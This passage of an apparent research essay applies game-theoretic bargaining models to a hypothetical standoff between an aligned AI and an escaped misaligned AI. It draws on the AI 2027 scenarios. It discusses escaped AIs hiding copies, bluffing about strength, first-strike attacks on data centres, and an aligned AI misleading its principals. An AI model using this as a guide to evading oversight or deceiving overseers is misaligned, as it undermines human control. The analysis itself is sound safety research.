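Kokotajlo and colleagues present their scenario as a forecast, not a recommendation. They don't endorse many of the decisions in either ending, and they think the slowdown ending makes optimistic assumptions about how easily developers could align an AI. They wrote the race ending first, by repeatedly asking what would most plausibly happen next. For the slowdown ending, they began from the same point and asked what would be most likely to leave people in control. In the scenario's notes, they describe this ending as harder to write because they were aiming for a good outcome from a difficult situation. The deal between Safer-4 and DeepCent-2 is therefore part of a story that the team wrote to end well.

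The race ending also has a Consensus-1, but there it is a compromise between two misaligned AIs, one American and one Chinese, and it serves their interests. The same mechanism can therefore keep the peace between AIs without benefiting people.

To prepare *AI 2027*, the team ran about 25 tabletop exercises, in which participants act out a crisis, and collected comments from more than 100 people. The team still calls its task impossible and compares it to predicting the course of a third world war. Predicting the strategy of an AI that surpasses the best humans is even harder, and the team compares that to predicting the moves of a much stronger chess player.

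The later scenario has similar limits. Its author considers it plausible that the deal would hold, but also that it would collapse, leading to a takeover attempt by Agent-4 and Deep-2 and a world war. He chose the version in which it holds largely because that was easier to model. Kokotajlo, commenting on the story, finds the sequence of upheaval and grand treaty a bit too fast and optimistic. He suggests that the United States might instead have kept racing and won everything, or that a third world war might have broken out. He still takes the sequence seriously because similar things happen quite often in his group's tabletop exercises. Those exercises are some evidence about how people behave when they play these roles, but weaker evidence about how AIs would behave.

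The second story's author was surprised that his ending was so close to that of *AI 2027*, given how different the earlier events were. He first tried an ending without Consensus-1, and then one in which Consensus-1 protected the interests of many nations, but both ran into problems. He admits that he took Consensus-1 from *AI 2027*, and he doesn't know whether the similarity reflects a lack of imagination or something real about the situation. Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, who wrote *AI 2027* with three others, were also heavily involved in choosing the events of the second story. The two scenarios therefore shouldn't count as independent predictions that AIs would settle in this way.

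A scenario can show that a set of assumptions is consistent, and it can reveal practical problems that a formula leaves out. For example, the bargaining model omits the limits on how fast factories can make chips, which might make the months after an agreement especially dangerous. But a scenario doesn't show how likely its ending is. Each added event makes the story more vivid but less probable. If a settlement depends on ten events, and each has an 80% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the chance of the whole sequence is only about 11%.

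Both stories also make it easy for the AIs to agree on how strong each side is. Safer-4 and DeepCent-2 never dispute it, and Elara-3 accepts its rivals' account of their weapons because it matches what Elara-3 already suspected. An AI that wanted a larger share of space would have an incentive to exaggerate its arsenal, and if Elara-3 had taken the message for a bluff, the same starting point could have led to war.

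## Hidden strength and hidden resolve

Two AIs may know that a range of settlements exists without knowing where it ends. Each then has to guess how little the other would accept, and a wrong guess can start a war. One side may not know the other's strength, for example because it hasn't discovered the other's weapons or plans. It may also not know the other's resolve, or willingness to fight, which depends on how much the other would lose in a war relative to what it could gain. Fearon shows that two sides that agree about who would probably win can still fight, because one misjudges how much the other wants to avoid a war.

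### A demand that risks war

Suppose again that the aligned AI has a 70% chance of winning and that war would cost it 0.1. It doesn't know the misaligned AI's cost of war, b, only that b is equally likely to be any value between 0 and 0.2. The aligned AI makes one take-it-or-leave-it demand, and the misaligned AI either accepts or fights.

War is worth 0.3 − b to the misaligned AI. If the aligned AI demands a share x, the misaligned AI is left with 1 − x, so it accepts whenever b is at least x − 0.7. A demand of 0.70 is therefore safe, because even an AI that loses nothing by fighting does as well by accepting. For demands between 0.70 and 0.90, the chance of refusal is (x − 0.7)/0.2. The aligned AI gets x if its rival accepts and 0.6 on average if they fight, so it expects:

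x(0.9 − x)/0.2 + 0.6(x − 0.7)/0.2

This is highest when x = 0.75.

| Demand | Chance of war | What the aligned AI expects |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0% | 0.700 |
| 0.75 | 25% | 0.7125 |
| 0.80 | 50% | 0.700 |
| 0.85 | 75% | 0.6625 |
| 0.90 | 100% | 0.600 |

The aligned AI's best demand leads to war in a quarter of cases. It accepts this risk because a higher demand gets it more whenever the misaligned AI turns out to have a lot to lose from war. Compared with the safe demand, the aligned AI gains only 0.0125 on average, while the misaligned AI loses about 0.044. The difference, about 0.031, is the value that war destroys on average.

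The size of the gamble depends on how much the aligned AI would lose by fighting. If it would lose nothing, it would demand 0.80 and fight half the time. If it would lose 0.2 or more, it would make the safe demand. An AI that gives great weight to human deaths will therefore take fewer risks, but it will also settle for less.

The aligned AI would avoid every war in this example if it could reliably learn whether b is above 0.05. If b is above 0.05, it would demand 0.75, and every such rival would accept. If b is below 0.05, a demand above 0.70 would no longer be worth the risk, so it would make the safe demand of 0.70.

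### Why talk does not help

The aligned AI would learn nothing by asking. If it believed the answers, a misaligned AI would keep 0.30 of the prize by answering "below 0.05" but only 0.25 by answering "above 0.05", so every misaligned AI would give the first answer. The aligned AI would therefore go back to demanding 0.75.

Fearon proves a more general version of this. In his model, the side facing a demand can first announce which interests it would fight for, and making the announcement doesn't lower its payoff. Unless the other side chooses its demand at random, it makes the same demand whatever it hears, and the risk of war is the same as without an announcement.

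His main historical example is the crisis of July 1914. On 21 July, the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia could not tolerate Austria-Hungary threatening Serbia or taking military measures against it. The warning was true, but it had little effect in Berlin because German leaders knew that Russia would have said the same thing if it were bluffing. Three days earlier, the German foreign secretary had predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg". The German chancellor concealed how strongly Germany supported Austria's plans because he didn't want Germany to look like the aggressor. For the same reason, he avoided asking Britain directly what it would do.

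Hidden strength caused similar trouble in 1904. Russian leaders were almost certain that they could defeat Japan, while Japan's chief of staff put his country's chances at 50% if it attacked immediately. The Japanese knew more than the Russians about recent improvements in the Japanese army and had much better intelligence about Russian weaknesses. Russia refused to compromise because it thought Japan wouldn't dare to attack. Japan couldn't correct this mistake by announcing that its army was good, since the Russians had no reason to believe it.

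A signal is more convincing if a weaker or less determined side would be unwilling to send it. States mobilise troops, build weapons or sign alliances partly to send such signals. A misaligned AI could attack a well-defended data centre, sacrificing some of its own hardware, to show that it doesn't fear losses. But the attack could start the war it was meant to prevent. Fearon concludes that such signals don't generally remove the risk of miscalculation and may increase it, because the most convincing ones often make war more likely.

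### What these two AIs would hide

A misaligned AI that has escaped may be running copies of itself on machines that nobody has found. These copies make it harder to defeat, so it would like its rival to know that they exist. But evidence of where they are would help people shut them down. Baliga and Sjöström describe a similar problem for rebel groups, whose strength may depend on secret sources of money. If a group reveals those sources to prove its strength, the government can block them. Some weapons also become less effective once they are revealed. For example, an AI that demonstrates an unknown flaw in its rival's software gives the rival a chance to fix it.

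Other capabilities may be untested, so even their owner doesn't know how well they would work. This becomes a problem if one AI has run tests that its rival hasn't seen. If both are equally ignorant, they can bargain over the average odds. The two could also know exactly what weapons each side has but have different evidence about which ones matter. Before the First World War, British leaders were confident because of their country's wealth, and German leaders because of their military technology and strategy. An aligned AI with most of the world's computing power and a misaligned AI with engineered viruses could be in the same position.

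A misaligned AI's fear of destruction may be even harder to judge. People can guess how much a foreign leader fears death because they share the leader's biology. An AI might care a great deal about its own survival, or not at all if another system with the same goals would survive. A trained neural network's preferences aren't written down anywhere, and Clifton asks how hard it would be for an AI to prove how much it values conflict relative to peace even if its preferences were written down explicitly.

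The misaligned AI may also doubt that the aligned AI is really aligned. This affects how much the misaligned AI can demand, since an AI that dreads human deaths will concede more to avoid a war than one that only pretends to care. The aligned AI therefore has a reason to seem indifferent to casualties when it talks to its rival. But its principals need evidence that it cares about casualties to decide whether to trust it with computing power and weapons, and a secretly misaligned system would also try to reassure them. If the principals can watch the negotiations, an aligned AI that pretends to be indifferent could lose their support.

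### Whether any procedure can guarantee peace

A take-it-or-leave-it demand is only one way to bargain. Mechanism design, a branch of economics, studies what any set of rules could achieve when each party uses its private information to its own advantage. Baliga and Sjöström review its results on war, including work by Bester and Wärneryd (2006) and by Fey and Ramsay (2011). What the rules can achieve depends on whether the hidden fact is resolve or strength.

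When the costs of war are the only hidden information, a mediator can guarantee peace by proposing a split in proportion to the two sides' chances of winning, here 0.70 to 0.30. Both sides prefer this split to war, whatever their exact costs. But the aligned AI expects 0.7125 from its best demand and only 0.70 from the mediator's split, so it may prefer to risk war if it can issue an ultimatum and commit to it. Baliga and Sjöström show that when the rival has two possible costs, no procedure gives the side making the demand a better result than an ultimatum. War then results from the aligned AI's attempt to get better terms, and its principals could prevent war by telling it to accept the proportional split.

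Hidden strength is a harder problem. Suppose the misaligned AI is either weak, with a 20% chance of winning, or strong, with a 60% chance. The aligned AI thinks there is a 25% chance that its rival is strong, so its overall chance of winning is still 70%. War costs the aligned AI 0.1 and the misaligned AI 0.05, and both sides know these costs. A strong misaligned AI expects 0.55 from war and a weak one expects 0.15.

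To be certain of peace, the aligned AI would have to offer 0.55 to every rival. That would leave it with 0.45, less than the 0.60 it expects from fighting. It could offer 0.55 only to rivals that claim to be strong, but then weak rivals would claim to be strong too. Making the claim has to be dangerous enough that a weak rival prefers to admit its weakness and take less.

Baliga and Sjöström's formula gives the smallest risk of war that removes a weak AI's incentive to bluff. An AI that claims to be strong must face war at least four times out of seven. At that minimum, a weak AI does equally well by admitting its weakness and accepting a share of about 0.32. Since a quarter of the possible rivals are strong, war happens in at least about 14% of cases under any procedure that both sides would join voluntarily. An ultimatum would lead to war in 25% of cases, because the aligned AI's best demand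 would leave its rival only 0.15, and every strong rival would fight rather than accept that.

Peace can be guaranteed in this model only if the combined costs of war are at least 0.30, which is the chance that the rival is weak (0.75) multiplied by the gap between the two possible odds (0.4). The combined costs are 0.15, so peace is not guaranteed.

The risk can be higher when both sides hide their strength. Suppose that each AI's hidden strength can change the aligned AI's chance of winning by up to 0.3, so that the chance ranges from 0.4 to 1.0 and averages 0.7. If the combined costs of war are 0.15 of the prize's value, every procedure leads to war at least 25% of the time. If they were 0.30, peace could be guaranteed. For a prize ten times as valuable, the same 0.15 would shrink to 0.015, and the minimum risk of war would be 47.5%. Hidden strength is therefore especially dangerous in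 a dispute over a prize as valuable as space.

Without any negotiation, the risk can be much higher than these minimums. Take two AIs of equal average strength that each hold half of the prize and would each lose 0.05 in a war, with the same amount of hidden strength as before. Each chooses whether to attack or hold back. Holding back prevents war only if the rival also holds back, and weak AIs are the most likely to do that. Each AI therefore reasons that if holding back would keep the peace, its rival is probably weak, which makes attacking look better. In Baliga and Sjöström's model, only the weakest third on each side hold back, so war breaks out in eight cases out of nine. The best procedure could not reduce the risk below one in three.

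A mediator can help by concealing information as well as collecting it. If an AI learned during negotiations that its rival was weak, it might attack instead of signing. Baliga and Sjöström describe work by Hörner, Morelli and Squintani in which each side reports privately to a mediator, who recommends a settlement without revealing exactly what the other side reported. Two superintelligences might struggle to agree on a mediator that neither could corrupt.

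### Whether superintelligences would simply reveal the facts

These limits apply when a side cannot prove its claims. AIs may be able to prove theirs, which is a common reason for optimism about them. Software can be copied and inspected in ways that a general's mind cannot, so perhaps two superintelligences would show each other the facts and settle.

An argument known as unravelling, which DiGiovanni and Clifton trace to Grossman (1981) and Milgrom (1981), supports this view. Suppose the misaligned AI can let inspectors measure its strength. A strong AI will do so to get better terms, so the aligned AI can infer that a rival that refuses inspection is weak. If there are ten possible levels of strength, the strongest AI discloses first. The aligned AI then infers a lower average strength from silence, so the next strongest does better by disclosing too, and so on down to the weakest, which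 has nothing to gain by disclosing. The aligned AI therefore learns its rival's strength even if the rival is not honest by nature.

The argument requires the aligned AI to know that its rival could have disclosed its strength, because otherwise silence could just mean that the rival had no way to prove it. A strong rival must also gain something by disclosing its strength, and lose little. If the aligned AI can dictate terms, it will offer a rival that has proved its strength barely more than the 0.55 that the rival expects from war. Even a small loss from being inspected would then keep the rival silent.

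Unravelling can also fail because the evidence that would prove a country's strength would also expose a weak point. DiGiovanni and Clifton (2022), in *Commitment games with conditional information revelation*, give an example in which one country makes an offer to a second without knowing whether the second is weak or strong. The second country also has a weak point in one of two places, and the first doesn't know which. A sneak attack on the right place would benefit the first country, but an attack on the wrong place would harm it more than a successful attack would help, so it won't attack on a guess. Inspectors who measure the second country's strength would also discover where the weak point is.

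A strong second country then prefers to stay silent. If it admits the inspectors, it gets an offer worth no more to it than war and also suffers the sneak attack. If it refuses, the first country makes a low offer and they fight, unless the first country already thinks its rival is very likely to be strong. With the odds and costs from the earlier example, the aligned AI would make an offer that a strong rival would accept only if it were more than about 73% sure that its rival was strong.

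AIs could easily have this problem. DiGiovanni and Clifton point out that a neural network may not have cleanly separated parts, so an AI that shares its full code or weights to prove one fact may reveal other facts that its rival can exploit. An escaped AI that proves how many copies it has may also reveal where they are. If the AI could prove its strength without revealing anything else, the unravelling argument would apply again.

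### Disclosure with conditions attached

One way to separate these facts is to let copies of the AIs do the inspecting. In the final version of their paper, *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (2023), DiGiovanni and Clifton imagine that each AI puts a copy of itself in a secure box. The copies can read each other's full code but cannot act outside the box. They report only information that both AIs have agreed to release. If a copy tries to send out anything else, the box deletes its contents. The misaligned AI could then prove that it has a 60% chance of winning without revealing where its servers are.

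Their main result concerns AIs that can make disclosure conditional. Each AI submits a device, such as a computer program, that determines what to reveal and what to do after examining the other AI's device. In the simplest version, if the other side has submitted the agreed device, the device reveals its side's private information and carries out the agreed settlement. Otherwise, it reveals nothing and punishes the other side. In the example with the weak point, the second country would reveal its strength only if the first had bound itself to offer a fair share and not to use what it learned for an attack.

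DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that devices of this kind can support any feasible outcome that gives each side at least as much as it could expect if it deviated and the other side punished it, including outcomes in which nothing is wasted on war. The result avoids the limits from mechanism design because the settlement depends on verified facts, so a weak AI can no longer collect a strong AI's share by lying.

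The proof makes strong assumptions. It requires that neither AI can fake the information it discloses, that both devices are readable and binding, and that both AIs start from the same probabilities about what the other might be hiding. The AIs also need a random signal that both trust. DiGiovanni and Clifton say that neither human institutions nor current AI systems have the necessary transparency and commitment ability, and they present the result as an ideal standard.

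The simplest device also works only if the other AI uses the exact program it expects, so two AIs that wrote slightly different programs would fail to cooperate. DiGiovanni and Clifton therefore design a program that simulates what the other program would do. Two such programs could simulate each other forever, so each has a small chance of cooperating without checking further. A rival can exploit this, but if the chance is 1%, their formula limits the gain from cheating to about 2% of the largest payoff anyone could get in the game.

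Even if all the assumptions hold, the theorem shows only that a peaceful equilibrium exists, and the two AIs could still fail to reach it if they make incompatible commitments.

For this pair of AIs, the weakest assumption is probably that each can verify the other's code. An AI has to show that the code in the box is the code that controls its behaviour. Before handing over a copy, a misaligned AI could also delete the copy's memories of a weapon, so that the copy would honestly report that the weapon didn't exist. This deletion matters most if the AI is saving the weapon for a surprise attack after the settlement. It matters less if the AI wants to prove its strength, because its rival can ignore any weapon it doesn't show.

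Clifton adds that some facts may be too complex to disclose. For example, the only way to learn how willing a huge AI civilisation is to fight might be to simulate what it would do in many situations, which would take a lot of computation. Early AIs may also be able to start a war before they can inspect each other. He warns that partial progress on disclosure and commitment could make conflict worse, although perfecting both would remove this cause of war. The claim that superintelligences would reveal the facts is therefore plausible for mature systems that have built the necessary tools together, but much less so for an escaped AI and the system hunting it.

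### Simulated and small-scale wars

If two AIs can share secrets safely, they might also replace the war with a lottery. Clifton describes an arrangement in which a side discloses its strength and a secret military technology, on condition that the other side doesn't use the secret against it. They then draw lots for the prize, and each side has the same chance of getting it as it would have had in a war.

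In a simulated war, each AI would enter its forces and plans into a secure simulator, and both would bind themselves to accept the result. They wouldn't have to agree on the odds in advance. Suppose each AI believes it has a 70% chance of winning, and that in a real war the aligned AI would lose 0.1 of the total value at stake and its rival 0.05. The aligned AI would insist on at least 0.60 and its rival on at least 0.65, so no division could satisfy both. But each would value a simulated war at 0.70, because it avoids the losses from fighting, so both would prefer it to a real one. Simulation could therefore help even when the AIs reason differently and would still disagree after full disclosure.

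The two AIs would still have to agree on the simulator. An AI that relies on cyberattacks would want a model in which computer networks are fragile, and its rival would want one in which people repair them quickly. The simulator would also have to predict how governments and frightened populations would react to a war unlike any in history. If the AIs expect different results because they understand the world differently, they may disagree about how to build the simulator for the same reason.

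As with drawing lots, the loser might not honour the result, because a misaligned AI that lost the simulation would still expect 0.25 from a real war. The two sides could reduce this temptation by running the simulation thousands of times and dividing the prize according to how often each side won. The misaligned AI would then keep about 0.30, more than it expects from fighting. This would work only if neither side learned the other's secrets from the simulator, because a side that knew its rival's plans might improve its real chances enough to prefer war.

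The AIs could fight a small real battle instead of using a simulator. They could compete for a single data centre, or attack each other's software on an isolated network, and then settle the larger dispute based on the result. Weapons that work in a real fight are hard to fake. But each side would want to save its best weapons for a larger war, since using them would give the other side a chance to prepare. A small fight also reveals little about resolve, because an AI that fears a major war may still be willing to fight a minor one. And the fight could spread beyond its agreed boundaries.

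### Predicting particular wars

Private information can explain how a war happens, but it doesn't make wars predictable. *War Is in the Error Term* (Gartzke 1999) argues that this follows from Fearon's theory. Anything that both sides know about each other's strength and resolve is already reflected in their offers, so it gives them no reason to fight. War results from what they don't know and so can't take into account when they bargain. If a visible sign reliably showed that a demand would lead to war, a rational side would see it too and change the demand.

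Gartzke compares the problem to poker, where players bet only because they can't see each other's cards. If each player held the same known hand every round, the likely losers would stop betting. He concludes that researchers can identify pairs of states that might fight, but that predicting which of their crises will become wars may be little better than guessing.

Gartzke's illustration overstates the chance of war. He returns to Fearon's example of dividing $100, except that state A doesn't know how much state B would lose by fighting. He says A's best proposal is one that the average opponent would just accept, so war and peace are equally likely. But he ignores the $20 that A would lose by fighting, which gives it a reason to demand less. If B's cost is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $50, A does best to demand $65, and war follows 30% of the time. The chances would be equal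 only if fighting cost A nothing.

This correction doesn't affect his main argument. In the earlier example with the two AIs, the same demand of 0.75 leads to war if the misaligned AI's cost is 0.04 and to peace if it is 0.06. An outside observer who sees everything except that cost can only say the risk of war is 25%.

Researchers can still use the theory to identify what changes the risk. In the same example, the chance of war falls from 50% to zero as the aligned AI's own cost of fighting rises from 0 to 0.2. Gartzke himself considers research on signalling promising, because states that can communicate credibly should need to fight less often. Researchers can test such predictions by comparing many crises between states. But there may be only one standoff between a powerful aligned AI and a powerful misaligned one, and its outcome would be little evidence of whether anyone had estimated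 the risk correctly.

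## Promises that a shift in power would break

Two AIs could know everything about each other's strength and resolve and still go to war, because one of them might later gain by breaking a deal that both prefer today. Fearon distinguishes this commitment problem from ordinary mistrust. States often arm because they can't see each other's motives or fear that those motives will change. In a commitment problem, the motives are known and constant, and each side can foresee when the other will want to break the deal.

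Learning more about a rival can therefore make war more likely. In Powell's example, British leaders in the 1930s were at first unsure what Hitler wanted, and they offered larger and larger concessions in the hope of satisfying him. After he occupied the rest of Czechoslovakia in March 1939, they became increasingly confident that he wanted more than they would ever give.

Long civil wars also cast doubt on explanations based on private information. A quarter of civil wars last at least a decade, and after a few years both sides usually understand each other's abilities and resolve. Powell's *Commitment Problems and Shifting Power as a Cause of Conflict* describes the turn towards commitment problems as a research bet based on limited evidence, since no theorem rules out private information as the cause of long wars.

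### Attacking before a rival grows stronger

A preventive attack is an attack by a side that expects to be weaker later. Suppose the prize is worth 1 in each of two periods. The declining side would win a war with probability 0.8 in the first period but only 0.2 in the second. War reduces each side's payoff by 0.1, and the winner keeps the prize from then on.

If the declining side attacks now, it expects 0.8 × 2 − 0.1 = 1.5. To prevent this, the rising side could give the declining side the whole prize in the first period, which is worth 1. But in the second period the rising side could get 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7 by fighting, so it won't accept less, and the declining side can't count on more than 0.3. The declining side can therefore count on at most 1.3 from peace, which is less than 1.5, so it attacks.

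The rising side expects only 0.2 × 2 − 0.1 = 0.3 from this war. A binding split of 1.6 to 0.4 would leave each side 0.1 better off than fighting. The rising side would like to sign such a treaty, but everyone can see that it would break the treaty in the second period, because it would be due only 0.4 when it could get 0.7 by force.

Even 1.3 is optimistic, because it assumes the declining side will get the best terms available in the second period. If the rising side can dictate terms by then, it will offer only the 0.1 that the declining side expects from a late war. Peace is then worth 1.1 to the declining side.

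A smaller shift in power would leave room for peace. If the declining side's chance of winning fell only to 0.5, it could keep up to 0.6 in the second period, and a peace worth 1.6 in total would be better than attacking. If its chance fell to 0.4, peace and attacking would be worth the same. A more destructive war would also make peace more attractive relative to attacking. With the original shift and a cost of 0.2 to each side, attacking and the best credible peace would both be worth 1.4 to the declining side.

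### Which AI is rising

Goldstein applies this argument to AIs growing stronger than humanity, and others have applied it to governments racing to build superintelligence. When each side has an AI, it is less clear which side is declining. In the AI Futures Project's second scenario, the misaligned AIs are declining. But an escaped AI improving itself on hidden machines could be the rising side, which would give people a motive to attack it early.

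Both sides might also believe that they are declining. Each knows its own setbacks but has to guess how fast the other is progressing. If both guess too high, both may want to fight immediately.

The rising side could reduce its rival's fear by slowing its growth. In the example, it would do better to slow down and keep the peace than to be attacked, which would leave it with an expected payoff of 0.3. But if the aligned AI is the rising side, slowing down leaves people exposed to a dangerous rival for longer. It could also let a third system outside the agreement overtake both.

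Growth is less threatening if both sides share it. The odds of winning a war depend on relative strength, so neither side declines if both improve at the same rate. An aligned AI could keep the balance by giving its rival some of its computing power or discoveries. But it would then be arming a system whose goals people reject, and the same discovery might be much more useful to a side that specialises in attack.

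Hiding growth works only while the rival doesn't suspect it. Once both AIs know that secret progress is possible, the declining side may attack on suspicion, and a side that has stopped growing will struggle to prove it. Inspectors can count data centres more easily than they can detect a better training method running on the same chips.

### The advantage of striking first

Game Theory 101's *Preemptive War* warns against confusing preventive war with pre-emptive war. In a pre-emptive war, a side attacks because striking first brings an immediate advantage, even if neither side is growing more powerful.

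Suppose that the aligned AI wins with probability 0.7 if it attacks first and 0.4 if its rival does. The misaligned AI then wins with probability 0.6 if it attacks first and 0.3 if the aligned AI does. War reduces each side's payoff by 0.1. The aligned AI therefore expects 0.6 from striking first and the misaligned AI expects 0.5, and each would need at least that share to hold back. These shares add up to 1.1, which is more than the whole, so no peaceful division is stable.

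Peace is unstable when striking first raises a side's chance of winning by more than the two sides' combined costs of war. Here the gain is 0.3 and the combined costs are 0.2. Both sides would still prefer some divisions to the war that follows. If the aligned AI attacks first, war is worth 0.6 to it and 0.2 to its rival, so both would prefer a split of 0.7 to 0.3. But the misaligned AI could get 0.5 instead of 0.3 by launching a surprise attack, and the aligned AI knows this. This is why Powell treats first-strike advantage as a commitment problem.

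Game Theory 101 argues that first-strike advantages between states rarely exceed the costs of war, so pre-emptive wars should be uncommon. An advantage smaller than those costs still narrows the range of stable settlements. If striking first raised the aligned AI's chance of winning from 0.5 to 0.6, the range would be 0.1 wide instead of 0.2. Smaller misjudgements about strength could then prevent a deal.

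The advantage could be larger between AIs. Copies of one model run much the same software, so a single unknown flaw might let an attacker disable all of them at once. Data centres also depend on a limited number of power lines and cables. A cyberattack could do most of its damage before anyone noticed it. However, an attack that relies on a software flaw could fail if a routine update removes the flaw first.

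The two AIs may not be equally vulnerable. An escaped AI with copies on unknown machines is hard to disable in one attack, whereas an aligned AI that runs in a few well-known data centres is an easier target. One vulnerable side is enough to make peace unstable. Suppose the aligned AI wins with probability 0.55 if it strikes first but only 0.25 if it is attacked. The difference is again 0.3, and the misaligned AI would now need a share of 0.65 to refrain from attacking.

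Offline backups, varied software and widely dispersed hardware would reduce what an attacker could gain by surprise. Submarines serve a similar purpose for nuclear states, because an enemy can't destroy them all in a first strike. But inspectors can't count backups that are hidden to survive an attack, so this protection can make it harder for a side to show that it isn't secretly growing.

Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) argue in *The Armed Peace* that even a large, sudden shift in power isn't enough to cause war. In their model, two sides with limited resources alternate between bargaining and deciding whether to fight a battle. If both fight, either can collapse, but if only one fights, the other bears all the risk of collapse. The threat of a long and costly war would deter a surprise attack if it were credible, but the attacker doesn't believe it because the victim would want to settle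 as soon as possible.

Fighting can eventually solve this commitment problem by destroying so much that neither side has much to gain from continuing. By then, both may be worse off than if they had given up the prize at the start. Leventoğlu and Slantchev wanted to explain how such wars end. A commitment problem that causes a war should still exist after a few battles, yet 67 of the 104 interstate wars from 1816 to 1991 ended without total victory for either side.

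If this reasoning carries over to AIs, an aligned AI could find it especially hard to deter attacks. A rival that expects the aligned AI to seek peace as soon as people start dying could count on a short war after a surprise attack.

### Resources that bring more power

A concession can shift the balance of power if the two sides are bargaining over a source of military strength. Powell's examples are Czechoslovakia in the Munich crisis and the Golan Heights in the 1967 war. For AIs, the obvious examples are computing hardware, chip factories, robots and launch sites, which are part of what the sides are bargaining over and could also help either side win the rest by war.

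Suppose that the misaligned AI has a 25% chance of winning a war that would destroy 15% of the prize, and that both sides care mainly about the long run. It demands a large chip factory that would raise its chance to 50%. With the factory, it could insist on at least 0.5 × 0.85 = 0.425 of the prize, leaving the aligned AI with at most 0.575. The aligned AI expects 0.75 × 0.85, or about 0.64, from fighting before the transfer, so it refuses and fights. If a smaller factory would raise the misaligned AI's chance only to 35%, the aligned AI could keep up to 0.70 after the transfer, so agreeing could be better for it than fighting.

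A concession that makes the next demand harder to resist need not lead to war. Powell describes a 1996 analysis in which Fearon showed that the two sides never fight if small concessions change the odds of winning only slightly. The side that is gaining strength asks each time for just enough to leave its rival indifferent between giving in and fighting.

War can return if one side's chance of winning jumps, for example when the next piece of territory contains a mountain pass. In Fearon's version, a jump of any size is enough if the sides are patient, but Powell traces this to an assumption that makes the losses from war negligible in the long run. If war instead destroys a fraction d of the prize, only a jump of more than d/(1 − d) guarantees war. This threshold is about 0.18 when d is 0.15. A smaller jump can still cause war if the side that wants more can dictate terms.

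In Fearon's model, the side gaining power keeps demanding concessions until its share roughly matches its chance of winning a war. If each concession raises that chance by more than it raises the share, people could lose everything through a series of concessions, none of which was worth fighting a war to prevent.

This result also suggests that limited self-improvement by an AI can be tolerable if the resulting shift in power is small enough. Goldstein sees no obvious compromise over whether an AI may improve itself, since even limited self-improvement shifts power. An off-switch is harder to divide into steps. A switch could work on only half of an AI's copies, but it may be of little use if the other half can replace them.

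Access to the solar system could produce the largest shift of this kind. If industry in space doubled every year, a side that started one year earlier would have twice as much as the other side until materials ran short. Dividing the planets and asteroids fairly would not protect a side that arrived late.

### Powell's condition

Powell argues that a single mechanism underlies all three problems. *The Inefficient Use of Power* (Powell 2004) first set it out in a more general form. The paper compares the bargaining surplus with how much one side's outside option improves if its rival waits. The surplus is what remains of the prize after each side gets what it expects from fighting. If the improvement is larger than the surplus, war is certain, because even the whole surplus wouldn't compensate the declining side for waiting.

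Leaving out any discount for later benefits, let B be the total value of the prize. The rising side expects R from war now and R′ from war in the next period, and the declining side expects D from war now. The declining side can't trust any peace worth more than B − R′, so it attacks if D is greater than B − R′. Rearranging this gives Powell's inefficiency condition:

R′ − R > B − (R + D)

The table applies the condition to the three examples. In the second, the misaligned AI is deciding whether to hold back, which would let the aligned AI strike first.

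| What waiting or agreeing allows | Improvement in the rival's outside option | Bargaining surplus |
|---|---|---|
| The rival's chance of winning grows from 0.2 to 0.8 | 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.40 | 2 − 1.8 = 0.20 |
| The rival can strike first | 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.30 | 1 − 0.8 = 0.20 |
| The rival gets a large chip factory | 0.425 − 0.2125 ≈ 0.21 | 1 − 0.85 = 0.15 |

The condition also explains some coups and rebellions. In one model that Powell discusses, a government of the poor wants to prevent a coup during an economic crisis by promising the rich low taxes. The rich know that once the economy recovers, they will no longer be able to threaten a coup and the government will raise taxes again, so they stage one during the crisis. An aligned AI could face the same problem if its rival discovered a serious flaw in its defences. The rival would have reason to doubt any promise the AI made before repairing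 the flaw, because the AI would soon be strong enough to break it.

The struggle for power can also occur within one side. Suppose that a government with an aligned AI has a 70% chance of winning a war that would destroy 15% of the prize. Its leaders expect a 50% chance of staying in office if they settle, but 90% if they win the war. Whoever is in office controls 80% of the country's share, and the opposition gets the rest. By Powell's formula, the leaders would refuse any settlement that gave their country less than 88% of the prize, but the rival would concede no more than about 75%. The country as a whole would prefer a deal, but the opposition can't credibly promise to compensate the leaders if they lose office.

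Powell wonders whether shifts are often large enough to meet the condition. A country that is falling behind can usually spend less on consumption and more on weapons, and an aligned AI's principals could similarly move computing power from commercial products to defence. The strongest statistical evidence comes from American state politics, where parties that expect to lose power make their policies harder to reverse. But a few seats can shift all the power in a legislature because the rules give it to the majority, and no such rule applies in war.

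Evidence from wars suggests that outsiders can cause large shifts in power. Fearon and Laitin studied 30 civil wars, chosen at random from the 139 that began after 1945, and found that changes in foreign support for one side were associated with the end of the fighting. In most cases, those changes didn't seem to result from events in the war. A government that transferred its data centres from one AI to another could shift power just as suddenly.

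Powell's doubt is also weaker when the prize is space. If both sides are patient, the condition is met when the odds shift by more than d/(1 − d). If war would destroy 1.5% of the prize's value (d = 0.015), a shift of slightly more than 1.5 percentage points is enough.

### Attack and defence across interstellar distances

Whether the two sides would keep promises about space depends partly on whether one could conquer star systems that the other had already settled. One advantage for an attacker would be speed. A one-kilogram projectile at 99% of the speed of light has the energy of about 130 megatons of TNT, more than twice that of the largest nuclear bomb ever tested. If the attacker launched it from ten light years away, the light from the launch would reach the target only about 37 days before the projectile. The defender would also have to protect every valuable site, because the attacker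 could choose where to strike.

Defence may be easier than attack between stars, partly because an attacker has to accelerate everything it sends and, if it wants to capture a system, slow its forces down when they arrive. The defender already has its star's energy and its local industry. At the speeds an attacker would travel, hitting even a small grain of dust releases a lot of energy, so the defender might protect important sites with clouds of dust. The attacker would also have to aim using old information, because it would see a target ten light years away as it was ten years earlier, and its weapons would take at least another ten years to get there.

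Distance also makes it hard to disable a whole civilisation at once. Colonies many light years apart could survive an attack and retaliate, which reduces the advantage of striking first. All these arguments extrapolate from known physics to weapons that nobody has built, and a modest change in what engineers can achieve could reverse the conclusion.

If defence is much easier than attack, a division of space might hold without an enforcer once both sides have settled their shares. The rising side couldn't take back what it had given away, so the declining side would have less reason to attack early. But this protection would come too late for the most dangerous years. The first colony ships have to leave from the solar system, where a signal takes minutes or hours instead of years. Strong defences would also make early claims permanent, giving each side more reason to fight over who leaves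 first. If attack is easier, every colony is a possible threat, and the risk of surprise attack could last as long as both sides exist.

### Gradual transfers, growth limits and mutual dependence

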